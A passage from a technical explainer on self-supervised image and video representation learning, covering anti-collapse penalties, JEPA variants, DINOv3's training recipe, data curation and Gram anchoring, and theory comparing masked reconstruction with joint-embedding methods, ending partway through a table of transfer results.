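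Another approach adds a penalty that spreads the embeddings out directly. VICReg (2021) penalises any component of the embedding whose standard deviation across the batch falls below a set value, which a constant output would violate at once. It also penalises correlations between components, so that they don't all carry the same information. The KoLeo penalty, which DINOv2 and DINOv3 use, looks at each image's nearest neighbour in the batch:

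L_KoLeo = −(1/n) Σᵢ log dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance from embedding i to the closest other embedding among the n in the batch. Halving that distance adds 0.69 to the image's term, and the penalty grows without limit as two embeddings merge.

### Predicting the features of hidden regions

The methods so far mostly train a summary of the image, but dense tasks also need good patch tokens. iBOT (2021) trains both by combining DINO with masking. It replaces some of the student's patches with mask tokens and gives the teacher the complete crop. For each hidden patch, the teacher outputs a distribution over prototypes, and the student has to predict that distribution from the surrounding patches. The task resembles a masked autoencoder's, except that the target is the teacher's description of the patch, computed in context. If a hidden patch shows grass, the student can succeed by identifying it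 as grass, without reproducing each blade.

I-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture that a team at Meta published in 2023, learns only by predicting features. Its encoder processes a visible part of the image, and a predictor uses the resulting vectors and the positions of several hidden blocks to predict those blocks' features. The loss is the distance between these predictions and the features that a slow teacher computes from the complete image. *VJEPA* (2026), which develops a probabilistic version, says that I-JEPA learns highly semantic features without pixel reconstruction or hand-designed augmentations. In Englert and Dubbelman's runs of equal length, however, I-JEPA's ImageNet accuracy was closer to the masked autoencoder's than to that of DINOv2's method.

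V-JEPA does the same with video. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, write its loss as

L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i ∈ M} ‖P(E(x), Δ)ᵢ − sg(Ē(y)ᵢ)‖₁

where x is the masked video, y the complete one and M the set of hidden patches. E is the encoder, Ē the slow teacher, and P the predictor, which also receives the hidden positions Δ. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, and the bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute differences.

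This loss has a weakness that pixel reconstruction doesn't share to the same degree. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained a linear head on the frozen features of V-JEPA 2, it scored only 22.2 on ADE20K segmentation. They suspected that, because the loss covers only hidden patches, the tokens of visible patches don't have to describe their own locations and can gather information about the whole scene. When they tested this by adding a loss on the visible patches, the segmentation score rose to 33.8 and depth error fell by about 30%, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 72.6%. Also applying the loss at several depths of the encoder raised ImageNet accuracy to 80.8% and segmentation to 38.6. The finished encoder, with up to 2 billion parameters and far more training images, reached 85.5% on ImageNet and 47.9 on ADE20K.

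In the masked autoencoders of the previous section, adding visible patches to the loss made the features worse. The different targets probably explain the difference in results. A visible patch's pixels are already in the input, so predicting them teaches little, whereas the teacher's features for that patch depend on the whole video, including the parts hidden from the student. Copying is still a risk. When the visible patches had a large, fixed weight, accuracy on an action-recognition test fell from 72.8% to 51.1%. Mur-Labadia and colleagues got better results by giving more weight to visible patches close to a hidden one.

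Video can also improve features for single images. *W2REP* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) encodes one frame by itself, then uses that encoding and a summary of the rest of the clip to predict the features of regions in earlier or later frames. At equal computation, a frozen ViT-Base trained this way reached 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% for I-JEPA. Both figures are low because all training used one dataset of short clips, so the comparison is better evidence that time is a useful training signal than a guide to which encoder to use.

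### LeJEPA and other replacements for the slow teacher

By 2025, a typical recipe combined a slow teacher, stop-gradient, a predictor and several schedules for their settings, which developers had to tune together. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published in November 2025, replaces these with one penalty. Its loss has two parts. The first pulls the embeddings of an image's views towards their average. The second is the penalty, which discourages the embeddings of a batch from departing from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, one with equal spread in every direction.

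Testing how embeddings are distributed in a thousand dimensions is hard, so LeJEPA projects them onto many random directions and compares the projections onto each direction with a standard bell curve. If the projections onto every direction follow that curve, the embeddings must follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution. If the encoder collapsed, all the projections onto a given direction would have the same value, and the penalty would be large. Because this penalty discourages collapse, gradients can flow through all views, and the developer mainly has to choose the weight of the penalty.

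Balestriero and LeCun also argue that this distribution is best when the downstream task is unknown. Their ViT-Huge, trained on ImageNet's images alone, reached 79% on the ImageNet linear probe. DINOv3 scores 88%, but it has ten times the parameters and was trained on over a thousand times as many images, so we can't tell from these scores which loss is better.

*LeVJEPA* (2026) has since extended LeJEPA's approach to video. LeJEPA makes a good case that heuristics such as stop-gradient and a slow teacher are unnecessary, but other groups still use both, as in V-JEPA 2.1 (March 2026) and W2REP (September 2026).

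Other methods simplify the teacher instead of removing it. *Rethinking JEPA* first trains a teacher to predict pixels, then freezes it and trains a new student to predict its features. A fixed target can't drift towards a constant, so collapse isn't a concern. The students did better than V-JEPA 2 on video tests that kept the encoder frozen, even when the teacher was small and fairly weak. *LayerLock* (Erdogan, 2025) freezes the network's layers one after another during training and moves the prediction target from shallow features to deeper ones. This kept video models of up to 4 billion parameters from collapsing. The frozen teacher's success makes it less likely that slow averaging does more than provide a stable target.

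### How Meta trained DINOv3

DINOv3 combines most of these parts. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* traces the line from the first DINO, with models of 80 million parameters and 1 million training images, to DINOv2, with 1 billion parameters and 142 million images. The main DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on about twelve times as many images as DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues give its loss for the first million steps as

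L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_KoLeo

The DINO term uses the class token to compare distributions for whole crops, and the iBOT term compares them for hidden patches. Each term has its own head, with about 250,000 prototypes for crops and fewer than 100,000 for patches. Both use SwAV's balancing procedure instead of DINO's running average. The KoLeo term spreads out the class tokens within groups of 16 images.

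The program takes two global crops of 256 by 256 pixels and eight local crops of 112 by 112 pixels from every image. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, that makes 2 × 256 + 8 × 49 = 904 patches per image, or about 3.7 million for a batch of 4,096 images. The slow teacher processes only the global crops.

Developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule that ends at a preset step, so they have to choose the length of the run in advance. Siméoni and colleagues kept the learning rate and the teacher's averaging rate constant after a short warm-up, so they could keep training as long as test results improved. The main run, which produced the encoder, took 61,440 GPU-hours, or ten days on 256 GPUs. That is less than 1% of the 9 million GPU-hours they estimate for the whole project.

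### How much of the result comes from choosing the images

Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion Instagram images that had passed the platform's moderation. To balance this pool, they computed a DINOv2 embedding for each image and grouped the embeddings by k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its members. The lowest level had 200 million clusters, averaging 85 images each. They then clustered the centres into 8 million groups, and repeated this to get 800,000, 100,000 and finally 25,000.

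The program sampled evenly across this hierarchy, so a subject with a hundred times as many pictures as another doesn't get a hundred times the weight. It kept 1,689 million images, about one in ten. (The journal version of April 2026 rounds this to 1.7 billion and uses the name LVD-1689M for the whole training mixture.)

Clustering balances the collection without regard to any task. Siméoni and colleagues retrieved 28.5 million images that resemble the seed datasets to cover "visual concepts relevant for downstream tasks". The public datasets in the mixture are ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet and a set of street photographs.

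To measure the effect, Siméoni and colleagues trained the large model for 200,000 steps on each of four collections.

| Training images | Number | ImageNet, linear probe | iNaturalist | Paris landmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of the pool | 1.7 billion | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 1.7 billion | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval from seed datasets only | 139 million | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
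| Full mixture | 1.7 billion | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

iNaturalist tests the recognition of plant and animal species. Its score rose by 16.9 points from the random sample to the full mixture, with the same network and loss. Clustering alone accounts for 11.2 of those points, so most of the gain came from balance, which doesn't require anyone to name a target task. On ImageNet, clustering added only 0.6 points out of a possible 2.4, and the rest came with the seed and public datasets.

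The retrieved collection beat the clustered one on iNaturalist with a twelfth of the images. The short training schedule may exaggerate this advantage. At 4,096 images a step, 200,000 steps draw about 820 million images, less than half of a collection of 1.7 billion, so training was too short to show much of the benefit of the larger sets' size.

Although none of these procedures gave the network labels, calling the whole system "unsupervised" is misleading, because people's decisions about what is worth recognising shape the data. ImageNet's makers searched for pictures of chosen categories and had people check them, and retrieval extends such choices to the Instagram pool. Even the clustering depends on these choices indirectly, since it uses embeddings from DINOv2, whose own training set was retrieved using seed datasets.

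The sampling gives ImageNet further weight. One batch in ten consists of ImageNet alone, so the full million steps draw about 410 million ImageNet pictures, and each of its 1.3 million images appears more than 300 times. The other images appear about twice on average.

The training method doesn't require such curation. Siméoni and colleagues also trained a version on 493 million randomly sampled satellite images, with almost the same settings. But satellite images at a fixed resolution are much more uniform than Instagram posts. A team with raw images from a new field can't assume that DINOv3's loss will produce DINOv3's results, and balancing the collection by clustering seems the obvious first thing to try.

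### Why segmentation got worse during training

ImageNet accuracy rose throughout the million steps. Segmentation performance, which Siméoni and colleagues measured with a linear head on the Pascal VOC dataset, improved until about step 200,000, then declined and eventually fell below its early level.

They looked for the cause by computing one patch's cosine similarity with all the others. At 200,000 steps, a patch on an object resembled the rest of that object and little else. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled scattered, unrelated patches. Over the same period, patch tokens grew more similar to the class token. A classifier can benefit from a summary of the whole image in every token, but a segmentation head needs each token to represent what is at its own location.

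Siméoni and colleagues attribute the change to the balance between the losses, with the DINO term for whole crops gradually dominating the iBOT term for patches. Their evidence is mainly that the changes occurred together. The V-JEPA 2 experiments make the explanation more plausible, because the patch tokens there also represented their parts of the image poorly until a loss required it. The decline occurred even though the DINOv3 network already had four register tokens, extra vectors that can store global information in place of the patch tokens.

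### Gram anchoring

Siméoni and colleagues repaired the patch tokens with a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier, healthier version of the network, which they call the Gram teacher:

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²_F

Each row of the matrix X_S is one of the student's patch tokens, scaled to length one, and X_G is the same for the Gram teacher. Multiplying either matrix by its own transpose gives a Gram matrix, which contains the cosine similarity between every pair of patches. The double bars with the subscript F mean that the loss sums the squared differences between the two Gram matrices.

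In a simplified example, three patches show a dog's ear, the same dog's paw and some grass, and each patch's embedding has two numbers. The Gram teacher embeds the ear as (1, 0), the paw as (0.96, 0.28) and the grass as (0, 1). After long training, the student embeds the ear as (1, 0), the paw as (0.8, 0.6) and the grass as (0.6, 0.8).

| Pair | Gram teacher | Student | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
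| Ear and paw | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.026 |
| Ear and grass | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| Paw and grass | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.462 |

In the student, the paw resembles the grass more than it resembles the ear. The diagonal entries are all 1 in both networks, so they add nothing to the loss. Each pair occurs twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × 0.848, or about 1.70. Most of it comes from the two pairs that include the grass.

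If the student's embeddings were (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−1, 0), they would be the Gram teacher's vectors turned by 90 degrees. Every number would be different, but the three similarities would still be 0.96, 0 and 0.28, so the loss would be zero. The student can therefore keep improving its features as long as the relations between patches stay the same. A loss that compared the features directly would pull the student back to its state at an earlier step and undo some of what it had learned since.

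For a real global crop, the matrix covers 256 patches and 32,640 distinct pairs. Because the Gram teacher needs an additional pass for each crop, Siméoni and colleagues turned on the loss only after the first million steps. They took the Gram teacher from step 200,000 and replaced it every 10,000 steps with the current slow teacher. Most of the improvement appeared within 10,000 steps of turning on the loss. Turning it on at step 200,000 also works and prevents the damage, but takes more compute.

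An improved version runs the Gram teacher on the image at twice the usual resolution, then shrinks the resulting grid of features to the student's size, which averages out stray patches.

| After 1 million steps | ImageNet, linear probe | ADE20K segmentation | Indoor depth error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Gram anchoring | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 70,000 more steps with it | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
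| The same, with double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Segmentation improved by 5.4 points, while classification fell by 0.2 points. Siméoni and colleagues stress the choice of an early Gram teacher, but at double resolution, a Gram teacher from step 1,000,000, whose patch tokens had already deteriorated, still gave 54.9 on ADE20K. Smoothing from the higher resolution evidently accounts for much of the repair, and the early snapshot adds a little more.

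### One teacher, a family of smaller encoders

After this repair, the network was trained for another 10,000 steps on larger crops of mixed sizes to adapt it to higher resolutions. Gram anchoring was essential here too, because results on dense tasks fell significantly without it.

Few users can run a 6.7-billion-parameter network on every image, so Siméoni and colleagues distilled it into smaller ones. Each student trains with the same loss as before, but the large network, kept fixed, replaces the slow teacher. The students include Vision Transformers with 21, 29, 86, about 300 and about 840 million parameters, and four convolutional networks for devices that run convolutions more efficiently. The patch tokens stayed consistent during distillation, so the students didn't need Gram anchoring.

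Running the teacher takes the most compute, so the program trains several students at once, splitting the teacher's work across all the GPUs and sharing its outputs. Each additional student then adds only the compute for its own training. The largest student has an eighth of the teacher's parameters and performs about as well. All of these encoders, whatever their size, have features that derive from a single training run.

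DINOv3 appears to be the latest version of DINO as of October 2026. Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 is newer and also produces dense features for still images, but it learns by predicting features and trains on video as well as photographs.

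## Why would filling in or matching images produce features that serve other tasks?

Masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing colours, and joint-embedding encoders learn to give related views similar embeddings. The usual explanation for why the resulting features help with other tasks is that the parts of a photograph have common causes. The dog in a picture, its location and the direction of the light each affect many patches. If the encoder's output for a visible ear indicates a brown dog in evening light, the decoder can predict a hidden paw much better than it could from the ear's colours alone. Two crops of the picture also share these causes, so embeddings that represent the causes will be similar. Many practical tasks, such as sorting fungi or estimating distances, require information about the same causes.

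Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, explain the last step more precisely. Many perception tasks are redundant functions of the input, meaning that several different parts of an image each contain enough information to answer the question. If either half of a photograph is enough to recognise a dog, the two halves share that information, and training an encoder to predict one half from the other should reward it for representing what they share. This explanation gives less reason to expect useful features for tasks whose answer is in only one place, such as reading a serial number in the corner of a picture.

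Predicting pixels also limits what the encoder learns to represent. The best prediction is the average of the plausible fillings, so representing a cause lowers the loss only if the cause changes that average. If a hidden patch shows either gravel or smooth concrete of the same average grey, knowing which it is barely lowers the loss. Predicting features instead of pixels can avoid this problem.

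### A worked example

In a simplified example, each of an image's 196 patches is a single number, xᵢ = s + nᵢ. The signal s is the same for all patches of an image and has a variance of 1 across images. The noise nᵢ differs for every patch and has a variance of 9, so it accounts for nine tenths of a patch's variance. The downstream task depends only on s.

A plain autoencoder sees every patch and must reconstruct them all from a narrow code of, say, 20 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the linear code with the lowest error, which consists of the 20 uncorrelated combinations of patches with the largest variance. The first is the average of the patches, because s moves them all in the same direction, and this average is a good estimate of s. The other 19 numbers contain only noise.

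Now hide some patches and predict one of them from m visible ones. All the visible patches are equally informative, so each gets the same weight w. As an estimate of s, the weighted sum has an error variance of

(1 − mw)² + 9mw²

which is smallest at w = 1/(m + 9). The best prediction is therefore the sum of the visible patches divided by m + 9, and its error variance is 9/(m + 9). With 49 visible patches this is 0.16, so the prediction captures 84% of the variance in s, although each patch by itself is mostly noise. The same number is the best prediction for every hidden patch. Passing the decoder anything about the noise in the visible patches wouldn't lower the loss at all.

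The noise in a hidden patch remains unpredictable, so the error in predicting the patch's value falls only from 10 to 9.16. An encoder can go from capturing nothing about s to capturing most of it while the reconstruction loss falls by about 8%. This is one reason the loss is a poor measure of feature quality.

Matching views also produces an estimate of s. If the image is split into two views of 98 patches each, the averages of the two views have a correlation of 0.92, while one patch from each view gives a correlation of only 0.1. Training for agreement therefore favours the average, which estimates s, as long as something prevents collapse.

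In this example the plain autoencoder did store s, but in only one of its 20 numbers. It can miss almost all of s when some patches are noisier than others. Suppose one patch shows leaves moving in the wind and has a noise variance of 400. With a code of one number, the best plain autoencoder mostly copies the leaves, and its code explains about 1% of the variance in s. Masked prediction is hardly affected, because when the leaf patch is visible, the best prediction gives it about 1/44 of the weight of an ordinary patch, and the error variance is still 0.16.

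### A proof for unequal noise, and the value of fresh masks

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analyse a model of this kind, with one shared signal and noise whose strength varies from one coordinate to the next. For a linear autoencoder with a one-number code, they work out how much training gains by encoding the image along a direction r:

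plain reconstruction: rᵀΣr

masked prediction: ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the patches, diag Σ is its diagonal, and ρ is the share of patches the mask hides. In the leaves example, the diagonal entries are 10 for ordinary patches and 401 for the leaves, and every other entry is 1, the variance of s. Removing the diagonal removes the noise and keeps the signal. The full masked loss also contains a penalty for relying on noisy inputs.

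Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that masked training at least partly recovers the shared signal once the number of training images exceeds some fixed multiple of the number of values in an image. If the noise is uneven enough, plain reconstruction fails however large that multiple is. When the noise is equal everywhere, masking has no advantage in their calculations, as in the example above.

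They also ask how much it matters that MAE draws a new mask every time it uses an image. If each image has only K fixed masks, the number of images needed to start recovering a weak signal is proportional to

1 + (1/K) · (1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1)

At a masking ratio of 75%, this comes to 2.67 with one fixed mask, 1.17 with ten, and 1 with a fresh mask each time. So a single fixed mask requires nearly three times as many images as fresh masks do, while ten masks require only 17% more. The formula comes from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that doesn't give a proof, but simulations agree with it.

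Real networks also did better when trained with more varied masks. A BERT-type language model averaged 62.7 on eight language tasks with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks. For a ViT-Base trained on 100 of ImageNet's categories, fresh masks beat a fixed one when there was no random cropping or flipping. With cropping and flipping, the gap shrank, mainly because training with a fixed mask improved. A new crop puts different content under the same mask, so it also creates a new prediction task. The ViT comparison had only one run per setting. Medina Moreira and colleagues report that at suitable masking ratios, fresh masks alone did about as well as fresh masks with cropping. In the 2021 MAE experiments on all of ImageNet, however, dropping the crops and flips lowered the linear probe score by eight points. Fresh masks can probably replace only part of what cropping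 contributes.

### Why hiding too little permits copying

The model above assumes that noise is independent from patch to patch, which is far from true of real images. Suppose 8 of the 9 units of noise variance come from a texture that a patch shares with the one beside it, and only 1 unit is its own. If that neighbour is visible, multiplying its value by 0.9 predicts the hidden patch with an error of 1.90. Also knowing s exactly would lower the error only to 1.89. If the neighbour is hidden and no other patch has the texture, knowing s lowers the error from 10 to 9. Knowing s therefore reduces the error about 90 times as much when no visible patch shares the texture.

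Hiding more patches removes neighbours to copy from, but it also leaves fewer patches for estimating s. The table shows both effects for 196 patches, using the original noise variance of 9 for the estimate of s and ignoring the edges of the image.

| Share hidden | Visible patches | Error variance of the estimate of s | Hidden patches with no visible patch directly beside them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
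| 10% | 176 | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 98 | 0.08 | 6% |
| 75% | 49 | 0.16 | 32% |
| 90% | 20 | 0.31 | 66% |
| 98% | 4 | 0.69 | 92% |

The best masking ratio lies in between and depends on how far textures extend and how noisy the patches are, but the argument doesn't show that it should be 75% in particular.

Bisulco and colleagues derive the effect of masking for a linear autoencoder that reconstructs the visible patches as well as the hidden ones. Averaged over random masks, its loss is

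L = ‖X − (1 − ρ)XAB‖² + ρ(1 − ρ)‖GAB‖²

where each row of X is an image, A is the encoder and B the decoder. The first term is close to ordinary reconstruction. The matrix G contains only the correlations between pixels in the same patch, so the second term penalises reconstructions that depend on them. If pixels in different patches were uncorrelated, masked and plain training would have the same solutions. Masking makes a difference only because patches have something in common.

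They need not have an object in common. Bisulco and colleagues fitted plain and masked linear autoencoders to artificial data made of rings of 32 values, in which neighbouring values tend to be similar. The plain autoencoder learned smooth waves of different frequencies. The masked one, with patches of eight values and half of the patches hidden, put its largest weights on the values at the edges of each patch, since those are the most useful for predicting the adjacent patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, larger patches or higher masking ratios made the model draw on more distant pixels. In a depth-estimation test on street scenes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, masked training did better than plain reconstruction when the code was small.

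A linear model can use only correlations between pairs of pixels, which are too simple to describe an object such as a dog. These results explain how masking changes what a network learns, but they don't show that it learns about such objects.

### Can masking reach objects and scenes?

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) try to close this gap in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*. They describe an image as generated by a hierarchy of latent (unobserved) variables. High-level variables, such as what the object is, determine shapes. Shapes and further random details determine textures, which determine the pixels. For every mask, a unique smallest set of variables accounts for everything the visible and masked parts have in common. Kong and colleagues prove that an ideally trained masked autoencoder recovers exactly this set.

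If the mask covers a small piece of an ear, the set contains the variables behind the ear's texture. If it covers much of the dog but leaves parts visible, the set includes higher-level variables. When only a scrap of the image is visible, the set returns to low-level variables, because the scrap doesn't reflect everything that a high-level variable controls.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each step from causes to pixels must be invertible, but real scenes lose information whenever one object hides another. The theorem also assumes the number of dimensions in the shared set is known. It recovers the variables only up to a one-to-one transformation, which may be so nonlinear that a linear probe can't read them. The guarantee is therefore compatible with MAE's poor linear-probe results.

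Kong and colleagues tested the prediction by pretraining ViT-Base at five masking ratios. The detection scores below come from fine-tuned networks, and shape bias measures how much classification relies on outlines rather than textures. Higher probe and detection scores are better.

| Share hidden | ImageNet, linear probe | COCO detection | Shape bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47.5 | 30.5 | 0.14 |
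| 25% | 53.6 | 32.4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 34.9 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 39.7 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 63.0 | 37.2 | 0.20 |

Performance does peak and then fall. But the table gives little support to Kong and colleagues' other claim, that features learned with 90% of the image hidden resemble those learned with 10% hidden. The 90% model beats the 50% model on both recognition tests, and only its shape bias moves noticeably towards the 10% model's. Using the theory to predict where the peak should be also requires knowing the hierarchy behind the images, which nobody knows for photographs.

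Shin and colleagues traced how MAE learns to group patches by texture and colour, and they think this grouping is the shared information in Kong's theory. In the MAE encoder they examined, similarities between patches of the same image varied about 25 times as much as in MoCo's, a sign of much sharper groups. If they are right about the shared information, much of what MAE recovers in practice is lower-level than object categories.

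### Masking as an indirect form of matching

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, explain masking without assuming a hierarchy of causes. Suppose two images have different visible parts but the same hidden part. The decoder has to produce the same output for both, which pushes their encodings together, much as contrastive learning does with two views of one photograph. Zhang and colleagues represent this as an augmentation graph, in which every possible visible part is a point and the link between two points is stronger the more likely they are to have the same hidden part. They prove that

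L_MAE ≥ ½ L_align − ε + constant

where L_align is low when the network gives linked points similar outputs, and ε is the error the network would make if it only had to copy an unmasked input. A low reconstruction loss therefore implies that linked images have similar outputs.

Almost no links exist if the definition is taken literally, because two different photographs almost never match on 147 of 196 patches. The argument therefore has to count near-matches, which the theorem doesn't cover. The graph still gives a sensible explanation of how the masking ratio matters. Hiding more of two car pictures leaves parts that are more alike, such as two wheels, which strengthens the links between cars. If too little remains, cars also become linked to other objects. Zhang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the average pixel distance between images of the same class was smallest relative to the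 distance between classes when 70% of each image was hidden.

They also prove an upper bound on the error of a linear classifier that uses the encoder's features. The bound applies to a modified loss, U-MAE, which adds a penalty when unrelated images have similar embeddings. The paper gives no such bound for the ordinary MAE loss. The bound depends on the U-MAE loss, on ε and on how often the visible part no longer reveals the right category. It also contains several unspecified constants, so it shows what should reduce the error but can't predict an accuracy, and it may well exceed 100%.

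One of their experiments supports the shared-cause explanation more directly than the theorems do. A ViT-Base pretrained on 100 ImageNet categories reached 61.2% accuracy on a linear probe with masking and 17.4% without it. The network and the pixel targets were the same, so compressing and reconstructing images evidently isn't enough to explain the higher accuracy.

### The case against reconstructing pixels

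In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that reconstruction prioritizes the wrong information. They used PCA to sort the directions in which the pixels of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, vary. They then trained a small convolutional network to classify images filtered to keep only some of those directions. The network reached 45% accuracy with only the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the lowest-variance directions, which account for 20%.

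The directions with the most variance describe broad areas of brightness and colour, while edges and fine detail contribute little. A squared-error loss weights each direction by its variance, so an autoencoder with limited capacity uses that capacity for the broad areas. Even with enough capacity, the autoencoder learns the low-variance directions exponentially more slowly. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why MAE's features keep improving for more than a thousand epochs, long after the reconstructions look good.

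They also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An encoder can have much better features for classification without reconstructing images any better, and the reconstruction loss does not favor those features.

The argument fits the MAE experiments of 2021, where removing fine detail from the pixel targets made the features worse and normalising the patches made them better. But calling the high-variance directions "uninformative" overstates the case, since 45% accuracy is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. The filtering experiment also measures what the images contain rather than what an autoencoder has learned from them. Balestriero and LeCun find little conflict between reconstruction and classification for images without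 backgrounds, but more with cluttered backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution.

### When does matching views work better?

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compare the two approaches in a linear model where useful features and nuisances, such as the background, vary in separate directions. Augmentation adds random variation to each direction. If a direction has variance v in the data and augmentation adds variance a, their solutions rank it as follows:

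matching views: v/(v + a)

reconstruction: v²/(v + a)

Matching ranks a direction by the share of its variance that survives augmentation, regardless of how large the variance is. Reconstruction ranks it by that share multiplied by the variance. The table applies both formulas to invented numbers.

| Direction | Variance in the data | Variance added by augmentation | Rank value, matching | Rank value, reconstruction |
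| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful feature | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong nuisance | 9 | 20 | 0.31 | 2.79 |
| Weak nuisance | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If the code has room for only one number, matching ranks the useful feature above the strong nuisance, because augmentation scrambles the nuisance more. Reconstruction ranks the strong nuisance first, and would do so unless augmentation added a variance of more than 153 to it. For matching, the threshold is only 9. Augmentation doesn't change the weak nuisance, so matching ranks it above the useful feature, while reconstruction leaves it out because it is small.

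In this example, matching works better when the nuisance has more variance than the useful feature, and reconstruction works better when it has less. Van Assel and colleagues' general condition has the same form. They recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is weak and the developer doesn't know which augmentations would help, and joint embedding when irrelevant variation is strong, which they consider the normal case for real images.

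In the same linear model, both kinds of self-supervised learning can keep the nuisance even with unlimited data, unless the augmentations are suitable. With enough images, supervised learning ignores the nuisance whatever the augmentation, because it trains on many images that have the same label but different nuisances.

To test this on deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet images with increasing amounts of corruption. As pixelation went from mild to severe, MAE's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%. Across three types of corruption, MAE lost 25% of its accuracy on average and DINO about 11%. This is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that the loss caused the difference, because the two models, though both Vision Transformers, also differ in many other ways.

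### What masking and fine-tuning change

The ranking formula for reconstruction also shows why the kind of damage to the input matters. If augmentation adds the same amount of noise to every direction, v²/(v + a) still rises with v, so the directions with the most variance still come first. Balestriero and LeCun likewise prove that, for linear denoising autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere doesn't help any downstream task. Masking does change the order, and in their calculations it improved the fit between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100. On a set of Arabic digits, where the fit was already good, masks larger than a single pixel made it worse.

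So Balestriero and LeCun accept that masking can help, and the dispute is about how much of the problem it fixes. MAE's larger losses under corruption suggest that masking fixes only part of it, at least in the original design. The papers on the two sides aren't independent, since Balestriero also co-wrote the linear analysis of masking and the comparison with joint embedding.

Most of the criticism concerns frozen features. Adding U-MAE's penalty raised ViT-Large's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 62.2% to 65.8%, but fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, going from 83.3% to 83.2%. The penalty evidently made information easier for a linear probe to use without adding much that fine-tuning couldn't already reach, so the weakness matters mainly when the encoder stays frozen.

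Pixio matched or beat DINOv3 on several dense tasks with its encoder frozen, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that features learned from pixels are uninformative. But Yang and colleagues distilled that encoder from a much larger one, and Balestriero and LeCun expect a reconstructing encoder to capture the useful low-variance features if it is large enough and trains for long enough. Balestriero and LeCun also tested classification, where the layout of light and dark areas is often a distraction. Pixio did best at estimating depth, where that layout is plausibly valuable.

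### Why no encoder can suit every task

Which differences between images an encoder should ignore depends on the task, but developers choose some of them before training starts. Random colour changes make an encoder less sensitive to colour, which helps it recognise an apple in any light but hurts when the task is to judge whether the apple is ripe. Mirroring images at random removes the difference between a left hand and a right hand. Kong and colleagues think this built-in knowledge is probably why contrastive features do better than MAE's on linear probes. But it also makes features worse for some tasks. DINOv2's method, which trains for agreement between different crops, did far worse than MAE at estimating how a camera had rotated.

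The choice of training images, including curation like DINOv3's, also influences which distinctions an encoder learns. A cause can help prediction only if it varies across the collection, so an encoder trained only on daylight photographs can't lower its loss by representing whether it is day or night.

An embedding that is simpler than the image must leave out some information. If an encoder gives two images the same embedding, no head, however large, can tell them apart. An encoder could avoid this by keeping every detail, but then its embedding might be no more useful to the head than the pixels.

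A counting argument shows how far any encoder is from serving all tasks. A linear head that answers yes or no from an embedding of 1,024 numbers can reproduce exactly half of all possible labellings of 2,050 images, if their embeddings are in general position (with no special alignment between them). For 10,000 images, it can reproduce fewer than one in 10^1,500. These limits hold for every encoder with an embedding of that size, and pretraining only changes which labellings the head can reproduce.

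Nearly all of those labellings are arbitrary lists that nobody would want, so the limit is less severe in practice than the number makes it seem. Self-supervised training does well when the useful labellings depend on causes shared by parts of an image. The harder conflicts are between two sensible tasks, such as recognising an apple and judging its ripeness, when training for one discards information the other needs.

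## How well do the features transfer, and where do they fail?

One frozen encoder can suit a great many tasks, though none can suit them all. The strongest evidence comes from DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues kept its 6.7-billion-parameter network frozen and trained only heads, for tasks ranging from naming plant species to drawing boxes around objects. They ran many of the same tests on two families of caption-trained encoders, SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, whose largest version has 1.9 billion parameters. All the scores under the next two headings come from DINOv3's own developer.

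### Small heads on DINOv3

The head sizes in this table follow from DINOv3's embeddings, which have 4,096 numbers per token. The Transformer head's size is an estimate based on layers like ViT-Large's. Higher is better for every score except depth error.

| Test | What the test trains | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder (core) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Linear head, 4.1 million parameters | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
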